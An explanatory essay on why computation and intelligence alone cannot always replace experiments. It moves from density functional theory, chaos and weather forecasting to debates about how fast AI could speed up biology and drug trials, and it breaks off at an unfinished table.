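### The band gap of a crystal

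A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Suppose a physicist knows the composition and crystal structure of a material that nobody has made, and wants to predict its band gap to within 1%.

The exact method is to solve the Schrödinger equation for the wavefunction, which describes all the electrons together. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, 11 from sodium and 17 from chlorine. Even a coarse grid with 10 points in each dimension has 1,000 places where an electron could be. Because electrons repel one another, the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others, so the wavefunction needs a separate number for every combination of places. That makes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe,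 about 10⁸⁰. Many of the numbers repeat because electrons are interchangeable, but more than 10⁵⁰ different ones remain. The repeating unit of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, has 76 electrons, which raises the total, including repeats, to 10²²⁸.

Density functional theory (DFT) uses the electron density in place of the wavefunction. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density of a system in its lowest-energy state determines all its other properties. On the same grid the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham turned this into a practical method by replacing the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not interact but have the same total density. The computer starts with an estimate of the density, calculates the field it produces, solves a separate equation for each imaginary electron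 in that field, and adds up the electrons' densities to get a new total. It repeats this until the density stops changing. The amount of computation grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of electrons.

One term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, accounts for everything the imaginary electrons leave out. Nobody knows its exact form. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas. It is fast, but it often makes band gaps too small by a factor of two or more. Even a better functional would leave some of this error, because the energy levels of the imaginary electrons are not quite the energies needed to add or remove a real one.

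The GW method calculates those energies more directly, taking account of how the other electrons rearrange themselves around an added charge. In its standard form the work grows as N⁴. Suppose LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons, and that the two methods differ only in the power of N:

| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | about 2 years |
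| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Both methods count as efficient in complexity theory, but GW soon becomes impractical as systems grow. The example somewhat overstates the difficulty, since programmers have found versions of GW whose running time grows only as about N³ for large systems.

The extra work improves accuracy but does not guarantee an error within 1%. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev compared GW with measured band gaps. A quick version was sometimes wrong by 20% or more. A more thorough one was often very close, but was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Later versions with further corrections come closer to the measured values but take more computation.

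All these calculations describe a perfect crystal. The band gap of a real piece of silicon depends on its impurities and temperature, so even an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation could not predict the gap until someone had measured both.

Rough calculations are still useful for choosing what to measure. A chemist with 10,000 candidate materials can discard most of them with a fast method, apply a more accurate one to the rest, and make only the few that remain. This saves a lot of laboratory work even if the predictions are 20% off.

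### Why nobody will find a perfect functional

Even a brilliant theorist or a machine probably can't find a fast way to compute the exact functional. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proved that such a method would also give a fast way to solve every problem in QMA. QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a quantum computer can check quickly, given a suitable quantum state as evidence. It includes all of NP, and theorists believe that even quantum computers can't solve its hardest problems quickly.

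The proof uses the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the points of a grid and repel each other when two share a point. Schuch and Verstraete added a magnetic field with a separate setting at each point. They showed that these settings can encode any problem in QMA, so that the answer can be read from the lowest energy. They also showed that real electrons in a suitable electric field behave like this model. The exact functional is the same for all systems, because only the outside fields differ. Anyone who could compute it quickly could find the lowest energy by adjusting the density step by step. The search could not get stuck, because the energy has no local minimum above the lowest one.

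The theorem requires the error to shrink as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete note that a fixed accuracy is usually enough in practice, and that DFT is highly successful. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) shows that DFT with an approximate potential is still NP-complete in the worst case. Chemists nevertheless complete such calculations every day. The theorems don't settle how accurate a functional could be for real molecules while remaining practical to compute.

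### Functionals that learn

Theorists have designed hundreds of approximate functionals by hand, and the more accurate ones usually require more computation. A semi-local functional uses only the density and related quantities near each point. A hybrid functional also includes part of an energy term that depends on pairs of distant points. Hybrids are usually much more accurate for molecules, but their computing time grows as N⁴ instead of N³.

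Neural networks have weakened this trade-off. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a functional from Microsoft Research. Skala starts from the same local quantities as a semi-local functional and learns how distant points affect one another. Its current version was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them calculated with wavefunction methods that require too much computation for large molecules.

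The standard test, GMTKN55, consists of 55 sets of energies, mostly for molecules without transition metals. Skala's weighted average error on it is 2.80 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V, the best hybrid in the comparison. On a graphics processor, Skala's part of the calculation takes at most 30% longer than that of a good semi-local functional. Hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala.

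Chemists aim for errors below 1 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. Skala reaches this accuracy when predicting the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol on 183 molecules. Adding 17 molecules with more complicated electron arrangements raises the average to 1.23 kcal/mol.

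Skala's lead over the best hybrid disappears in a comparison with laboratory measurements. Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, tested several functionals on four sets of measured energies, including those for breaking bonds and removing electrons. ROSE is their own learned functional. Its input is the density matrix, which describes how the electrons at different points are related as well as how many there are at each point. The errors are in kcal/mol:

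| Functional | Type | Weighted error on GMTKN55 | Average error on measured energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | semi-local | 7.25 | 4.90 |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 6.38 | 3.50 |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 3.23 | 2.23 |
| Skala 1.1 | learned | 2.80 | 2.30 |
| ROSE | learned | 3.15 | 1.98 |

Skala does poorly on electron removal, with an average error of 5.01, but it does better than ωB97M-V on two of the other three sets. Both learned functionals need much less computation than the hybrids, so matching their accuracy is already a considerable gain.

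Much of Skala's accuracy comes from its training data. When Kulaev and colleagues trained Skala's design and ROSE on the same set of about 7,600 energies, ROSE did clearly better. About two-thirds of the reactions used to train the published Skala are not public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its accuracy comes from the network's design.

Skala's training data also contain little about transition metals, and it does not yet handle crystals. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, trained a functional called CIDER26SS on 2,670 examples that include metals and their surfaces. They tested it on the long-standing problem of predicting where carbon monoxide binds to platinum. Experiments show that the molecule sits on top of a single platinum atom, but semi-local functionals typically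 place it in a hollow between three. CIDER26SS predicted the correct site and a binding energy of 1.23 electronvolts, within the measured range of 1.20 to 1.28. A version trained without any data on solid platinum also predicted the correct site, with a binding energy of 1.22 electronvolts, which is good evidence that the functional learned something about metals in general.

CIDER26SS predicts band gaps for manganese oxide and nickel oxide more accurately than a common semi-local functional, but its gaps are still below the measured ones. Its training data contained no band gaps or insulating solids. It also gives only about a quarter of the reference energy for the weak attraction between oxygen and graphene, because it treats long-range forces poorly.

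A learned functional can work with very little training data if it builds on a good existing formula or has a narrow purpose. Paul, Kanungo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned Laplacian-level density functional from exact exchange-correlation potentials and energies*, trained one on only five atoms and three molecules, and it is competitive with good semi-local functionals on reaction energies. Alaa El-Din, v. Strachwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting by design*, trained one for water alone on as few as eight arrangements of atoms. Its errors are about 1 kcal/mol on some energies, but it sacrifices generality to reach that accuracy.

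A learned functional is trained mostly on the results of calculations that need more computing time, so it usually replaces another simulation rather than a measurement. Where those calculations also fail, there are no reliable data to train it on. Luise and colleagues acknowledge that accurate data remain hard to produce for strongly correlated systems, in which the electrons' motions depend so closely on one another that the usual approximations fail.

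### Moving atoms

Simulating a flowing liquid or a drug binding to a protein requires the forces on the atoms at millions of successive moments. Learned interatomic potentials estimate these forces from the atoms' positions alone, without modelling the electrons. In most designs, each atom's energy depends only on its neighbourhood, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations for training such potentials. The calculations had taken about six billion processor-hours. The laboratory said that a trained potential could produce results of DFT quality 10,000 times faster than DFT itself.

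Predictions that are only as accurate as DFT still contain DFT's errors, as Luise and colleagues point out. The choice of training structures can add further errors. Bowen Deng, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues found that three widely used potentials systematically underestimated energies and forces in unusual structures, probably because the training data consisted mostly of atoms near their resting positions. Training on a modest amount of extra data corrected much of the error.

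A faster potential does not reduce the number of steps. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one second of motion takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps. Anton 3, a supercomputer built for this work, performs about a million steps a second for a small protein in water and would need about 16 years. Extra processors do little to shorten this time, because each step has to start where the last one ended.

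If researchers need to know which shapes a protein takes, but not how it gets from one to another, a neural network can generate the shapes without simulating the motion between them. Microsoft researchers trained one such network, BioEmu, on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, together with measurements, and published it in 2025.

### Would quantum computers make chemistry easy?

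A quantum computer could hold the wavefunction of salt on the grid above in a few hundred quantum bits, and simulate how it changes over time in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. This is the main reason to expect quantum computers to be useful in chemistry. Shor's factoring method is not evidence that they will be, because finding the lowest energy of a system of electrons is NP-hard in the worst case and factoring probably is not.

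Chemists usually want to know a molecule's lowest energy rather than its motion. In 2005 Alán Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues showed how a quantum computer could find this energy using phase estimation. The computer starts from a guess at the lowest-energy state, and its chance of returning the right energy equals the squared overlap between the guess and the true state. If that chance is 1%, the computer needs about a hundred attempts on average. If the chance shrinks exponentially as the molecule grows, the number of attempts grows exponentially and the quantum computer loses its advantage.

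Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that in clusters of iron and sulphur atoms, like those in many enzymes, the overlap between simple guesses and the true lowest-energy state fell rapidly as the number of metal atoms rose. A better guess would help, but a molecule simple enough for a good guess is often simple enough for ordinary computers. The team also found that the computation needed for good classical approximations seemed to grow only polynomially for many systems. They concluded that nobody had yet found evidence that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in calculating lowest energies across chemistry in general.

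The usual example in arguments for quantum computing has been a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In January 2026 Huanchen Zhai, Chan and colleagues reported that they had calculated the lowest energy of a standard model of the cluster on ordinary computers, to within about 1 kcal/mol. The cluster therefore no longer supports the case for a quantum advantage, though the result does not rule one out for other molecules.

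The case for a quantum advantage is stronger in simulating how electrons move. Ryan Babbush and colleagues, also in 2023, showed that a quantum computer could simulate this motion exactly with fewer operations than some approximate classical methods need. Even for finding lowest energies, a polynomial speedup could be valuable once the machines are large and reliable enough. Lee and colleagues doubt only the exponential speedup.

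### Predicting what a cell will do

A human cell has around 10¹⁴ atoms, so nobody can simulate it atom by atom for even a second. Biologists use coarser models that rely heavily on measurements. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues simulated the whole life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They had to take more than 1,900 numbers from over 900 publications. In about 79% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive without a given gene.

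Human cells have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which form about 200 million pairs. No laboratory could test every pair in every type of cell, so a program that predicted the results would be useful. Several groups have trained large neural networks on gene activity in millions of cells, hoping to build a "virtual cell" that predicts the effects of switching a gene on or off.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such networks in *Nature Methods* in 2025. Their main data came from an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. They trained the networks on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other pairs. Adding the effects of the two single genes, which requires no data on pairs, gave more accurate predictions than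 any of the seven networks.

Adding the effects of two separate gene changes cannot reveal an interaction, where the combined effect differs from that sum. The experiment showed about 5,000 interactions among 124,000 possible cases, and no network found them better than a rule that predicted no change from untreated cells. For single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently beat a simple linear model or the average of the known responses. The linear model improved when trained on experiments that switched genes on or off in another type of cell, but data on undisturbed cells helped it much less.

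Henry Miller and colleagues blamed the scoring in an October 2025 preprint. They argued that a method can score well on the usual measures by predicting the average response for every gene, though such predictions contain no information about any particular gene. Most genes hardly respond to a given change, so a score that counts all genes equally mostly rewards predicting no response. On measures that give more weight to the genes that do respond, several neural networks beat the simple methods. This is a reasonable criticism of some comparisons, but it does not explain why the networks missed the interactions.

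The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported in June 2025 that its model State, trained on experiments on more than 100 million cells, predicted cells' responses in new settings better than simple methods did. The institute also started a yearly contest modelled on the one that AlphaFold won. In the first round, teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in human stem cells. Some teams raised their scores by rescaling their predictions, without making the predictions more realistic. Predicted protein structures are easier to judge because researchers agree on what a correct structure looks like.

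Cells may become predictable with enough data, as protein shapes did. But most proteins have one main shape, whereas a cell's response to losing a gene depends on the cell's type, its surroundings and the time since the loss, so biologists need many more experiments to cover the possibilities. For now, these models are most useful for choosing the next experiment.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

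Chaotic systems would remain unpredictable even with unlimited computing power, because any error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculates this effect for an idealised pinball machine in which a ball moves without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and is at least 5 centimetres from the others.

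Suppose two balls approach a disk of radius R = 2 centimetres on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved surface at points where its angle differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. If the next disk is L = 5 centimetres away, the balls are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart when they reach it. Each bounce therefore multiplies any uncertainty in a ball's position by at least five. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

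Making the measurement a million times more precise extends the prediction by only eight or nine bounces, much as a faster computer adds little to an exponential search. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position much more precisely than an atom's width without making its speed uncertain. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes more generally that even unlimited intelligence cannot make reliable long-range predictions of such systems.

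The limit applies to predicting what will happen in a particular case. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, which is why we know that July will be warmer than January in London. But in some systems, possibly including brains, the statistics also change chaotically. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that where a brain's activity is chaotic, even the most accurate physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second.

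### Is two weeks the limit for weather?

Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast the weather of a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. Small disturbances in the air grow quickly and spread to larger ones, so each further improvement in measuring today's weather extends the forecast by less. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that making the errors in a forecast's starting conditions ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts by up to five days.

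Neural networks have made forecasts faster and more accurate within this limit. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather data and produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. Its successor, GenCast, produces a range of possible forecasts for 15 days, and was more accurate than the leading conventional system of this kind on 97% of 1,320 measures. These networks have replaced much of the calculation, but each forecast still starts from observations by satellites, balloons and weather stations.

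In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until each forecast matched the weather that followed. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. They concluded that forecasts far beyond two weeks are possible, given accurate enough starting conditions.

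But they had to know the later weather to find those conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another network, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit was greatest at four days.

The networks may also be less chaotic than the real atmosphere. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather starting conditions that differed very slightly, and the differences did not grow rapidly, whereas in physical models they do. The network probably never learned the small-scale motions in which errors grow fastest. If so, the slow growth does not mean that the weather is predictable without limit, and a network's success with 30-day hindsight would not prove that the real limit is longer than two weeks. The two-week estimate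 also relies on imperfect models, so it could be somewhat wrong.

### When there may be no short cut

Even a process whose starting point is known exactly can be hard to predict. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running every step.

Wolfram's best-known example is rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, or the opposite colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column looks random. In a simpler system, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and a short formula gives the colour of any cell after a million steps. Nobody knows of a comparable formula for rule 30, but Wolfram has not proved that none exists. In 2019 he offered a prize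 for settling whether finding the nth cell of the middle column takes at least about n steps.

The evidence is firmer for rule 110, another of his systems. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting it is as hard as any problem in P. If theorists are right that some problems in P can't be sped up much by adding processors, predicting rule 110 takes many steps that must be done one after another.

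In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram argues that irreducibility limits what AI can predict, but that any irreducible system also has "pockets" of regularity that people or machines can find. In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld had shown that such regularity can appear when a system is described in less detail. They grouped the cells of some irreducible systems into blocks and found simple rules for how the blocks changed. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

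A computer can still simulate an irreducible process by running every step, sometimes faster than nature does, so irreducibility alone does not make an experiment necessary. Measurement is the better choice when the process has far more steps than a computer can run in a reasonable time. Anton 3, for example, would take 16 years to simulate one second of molecular motion.

### Controlling what one cannot predict

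People can often get the result they want without predicting far ahead. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores many points, and let it roll back to the flipper. AI Impacts acknowledges that they succeed by avoiding the part of the board where the motion is chaotic. Critics of the pinball argument conclude that we can infer little from a limit on prediction about the highest score a clever player could reach. They are right about the score, but the limit still matters to a scientist who needs to know where the ball will go.

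Sometimes a simple change makes a system predictable. An upside-down rigid pendulum normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. This works without measuring the pendulum's position. Where a prediction remains uncertain, an engineer can add a safety margin to cover the error.

Chaos can even reduce the energy needed to control a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA's ISEE-3 spacecraft was near a point between the Earth and the Sun where gravity makes a spacecraft's path very sensitive to small changes. It had little fuel left, so engineers used a series of small burns and several passes by the Moon to send it to a comet, which it reached in September 1985. They had to keep tracking the spacecraft, because each correction depended on where the last one had actually taken it.

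## How much does discovery depend on slow experiments?

When scientists cannot calculate an answer, they have to measure it, and many measurements take time that better thinking does not shorten. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this point in a 2008 essay responding to people who expected a superhuman AI to cure ageing soon after it was built. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

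Kelly argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how the body ages by reading everything biologists have published, because the papers don't contain enough data. The missing data must come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulating a cell at high speed doesn't avoid the wait, because somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expected AI to speed up discovery, but he denied that a flood of discoveries would follow within a day or a year.

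Existing papers sometimes contain more than their readers have noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found one set of papers reporting that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and another reporting that blood is unusually thick in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment based only on his reading, but finding out whether it worked required testing it on patients. In 1989 doctors reported a trial with 32 patients in which it helped those with the milder form of the syndrome.

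### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, makes a much bolder claim about what thought can achieve. His story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and within a month and a half their flickers have encoded 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. People work out that the message is a picture of objects in a universe with different physics. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and after a few of them physicists can predict the next one almost exactly.

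Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can infer. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so it takes at least ten bits to single out one of 1,024 equally likely theories. But an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has more than seven million bits, so three frames would be plenty if only the number of bits mattered.

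The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that nearly all of those bits are about the wrong things. Newton's theory implies that two falling apples attract each other, but the force between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart is only about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicately hung rod and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

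The frames also fit too many theories. The apples might fall because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, so a preference for simple theories counts against it. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from effects that no webcam could record, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal adds that the apple in his example picture came from an animation, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory nor general relativity.

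Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims that a great mind would think of the right theory, while titotal mostly attacks the stronger claim that such a mind would have good reason to believe that theory. titotal also accepts that an AI with all the experimental results of the past few centuries could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the second picture rules out one of the two leading theories and the third forces a major correction. Later, when the humans want to build machines in the other universe, they have to trick someone there into mixing vials.

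Physicists have sometimes had to wait for evidence. Einstein reached general relativity in 1915 largely by reasoning from known facts, and in 1916 he predicted gravitational waves. Nobody detected one until 2015, when physicists had a sensitive enough instrument.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

How much extra intelligence helps probably depends on the task. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows a way of thinking about this from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, more pilots add little. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking the same question about "marginal returns to intelligence": how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.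 It has no body, but it can direct people and control laboratory equipment. He lists five things that could still hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
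- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and it is hard to isolate the effect of one part of human metabolism from thousands of others.
- **Human constraints.** Trials need permission and volunteers, and people may refuse to use a technology that works.
- **Physical laws.** No signal travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

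Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen with time, and that only the physical laws are absolute. While an AI waits for an animal experiment, it could develop a cell-based test to replace the experiment, or design an instrument to collect the missing data.

He forecasts that such an AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people make many of them, often on small budgets, and because many do not depend on one another. He also thinks some came much later than they could have. Biologists first saw CRISPR in bacteria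 in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

Greater intelligence might have saved some of the years it took to develop CRISPR gene editing, but several of the steps needed new data. In 1987, Japanese researchers described an unexplained repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. In 2005, three groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see only because other people had sequenced those viruses in the meantime. In 2007, a team at the food company Danisco showed by experiment that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and the editing tool followed in 2012.

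Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup because experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat and correct them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The first rate is at least as fast as the second, so his doubt is more about how soon the progress can begin than about how fast it can go. If the first round of experiments takes three years, no result that depends on it can arrive in year one, although thousands of projects could finish together in year four.

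### Has he changed his mind?

Amodei's forecast has stayed the same in 2026, but he now pays more attention to regulation. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a century of scientific and economic progress would probably fit into a decade, and that many effects of powerful AI may come a few years after the AI itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in the year, he warns that a surge in new drug candidates will overload regulators unless they reform. He wants them to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some tests, such as toxicity tests in several animal species.

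Amodei told the medical news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the surrounding infrastructure. A month later he repeated his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

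News reports often omit that the 5 to 10 years in the 2024 essay begin only when the powerful AI exists. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026), for example, gives the same 5 to 10 years without that starting point. By November the promise had become part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) describes a video that the company made for them before selling its shares to the public.

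Mion also reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, discovered a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. If it does, it will be the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind.

### Sixteen years for one drug

The figures below show how long each stage of a typical drug programme takes. Those for the work before human trials are estimates published in 2010 by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. Those for the trials come from a study by the trade association BIO and its partners, which covered 9,704 programmes between 2011 and 2020.

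| Stage | Average time | Share that reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound and improving it | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2: first real test of whether it works, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3: confirmation, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
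| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 91% (approved) |

Developing a drug takes 16 years in total, 10.5 of them after the first human dose. A paper by OpenAI gives a lower average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials, and Amodei gives 7 to 8 years for the whole regulatory pipeline. BIO's figure of 10.5 years is probably higher because it includes the gaps between phases, when companies analyse results and raise money.

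If an AI could do the first stage in an afternoon, the total would fall only from 16 years to 11.5. There is more room for improvement in the last column. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved, so companies start human trials of about thirteen drugs for each one that reaches patients. If twice as many passed phase 2, companies would need to start trials of only six or seven.

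### What the waiting is for

Some experiments are slow because researchers have to wait for biological processes. After Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in two days. Emergency approval in the United States came eleven months later. In the final trial, researchers gave 30,420 people two injections four weeks apart, then had to wait for some of them to fall ill. The main analysis counted 196 cases, 185 of them among people who had received a placebo. The trial would have taken longer if the virus had been spreading more slowly.

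Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly. An 18-month trial tested the drug lecanemab in 1,795 patients, whose symptoms doctors scored on an 18-point scale. Patients on a placebo got worse by 1.66 points on average, and those on lecanemab by 0.45 points less. Even a drug that stopped the decline completely could have made a difference of only 1.66 points in that time. But if the decline is steady, such a drug would have matched lecanemab's 0.45-point difference after about five months.

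Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that excellent drugs would get through much faster. The usual rule of thumb for trial size supports this. Each of a trial's two groups needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. A drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, and one with d = 0.8 needs about 25.

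Tests for side effects do not shrink in the same way. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, doctors must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. If the harm appears only after five years, they must also wait five years. A trial can therefore show quickly that an excellent drug works without showing that it is safe in the long run, though many patients with a fatal disease would accept that risk.

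In particle physics, most of the waiting is for equipment. In 1964 Peter Higgs predicted the particle now named after him. The member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first protons went round it in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection damaged part of the machine, which took more than a year to repair. Physicists announced the discovery in July 2012, 48 years after the prediction. The particle decays in about 10⁻²² seconds, so almost none of this delay came from the speed of the process being studied. But only one collision in a few billion produces a Higgs particle, so physicists had to keep the machine running until they had collected enough of them.

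Better analysis reduced the number of collisions that some Higgs searches needed. In a 2018 review, Alexander Radovic and colleagues estimated that two of the searches would have needed 51% and 85% more data to do as well without machine learning. But no analysis could have found the particle in collisions with too little energy to produce it. A larger collider that CERN has proposed could not start before the 2040s. An AI might speed up its design and construction, as Amodei suggests, but building it would still require digging a tunnel about 91 kilometres long.

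Rules and organisation account for much of the rest of the delay. In March 2020 researchers in Oxford set up RECOVERY, a trial of several existing drugs in British hospitals, and enrolled the first patient nine days after they began drafting the plan. By the middle of June they had compared more than 6,000 patients and knew that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among those on ventilators by about a third. It helped that the disease ran its course within weeks. But trials for equally short illnesses often take years, because the organisers of each one have to find hospitals, sign contracts and recruit patients from scratch.

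Better drug design does not remove such delays. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei guessed that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this idea common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress today. Amodei would presumably reply by pointing to the reforms he proposed in 2026. Both therefore expect the gains to depend partly on government decisions, which an AI can advise on but not make.

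### When a better test beats a bigger search

Since 1950 chemists have become far faster at making and testing compounds, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has doubled roughly every nine years. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in a 2016 paper, *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They modelled drug discovery as a search for rare successes, using laboratory tests whose results correlate only partly with what happens in patients. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranks drugs perfectly, and 0 that it does no better than chance. They found that raising the correlation by 0.1 could improve the search as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

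A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that both the test scores and the true quality of the compounds follow a bell curve, and that a company picks the compound with the highest score. The table gives the expected quality of its choice, in standard deviations above the average compound:

| Compounds tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
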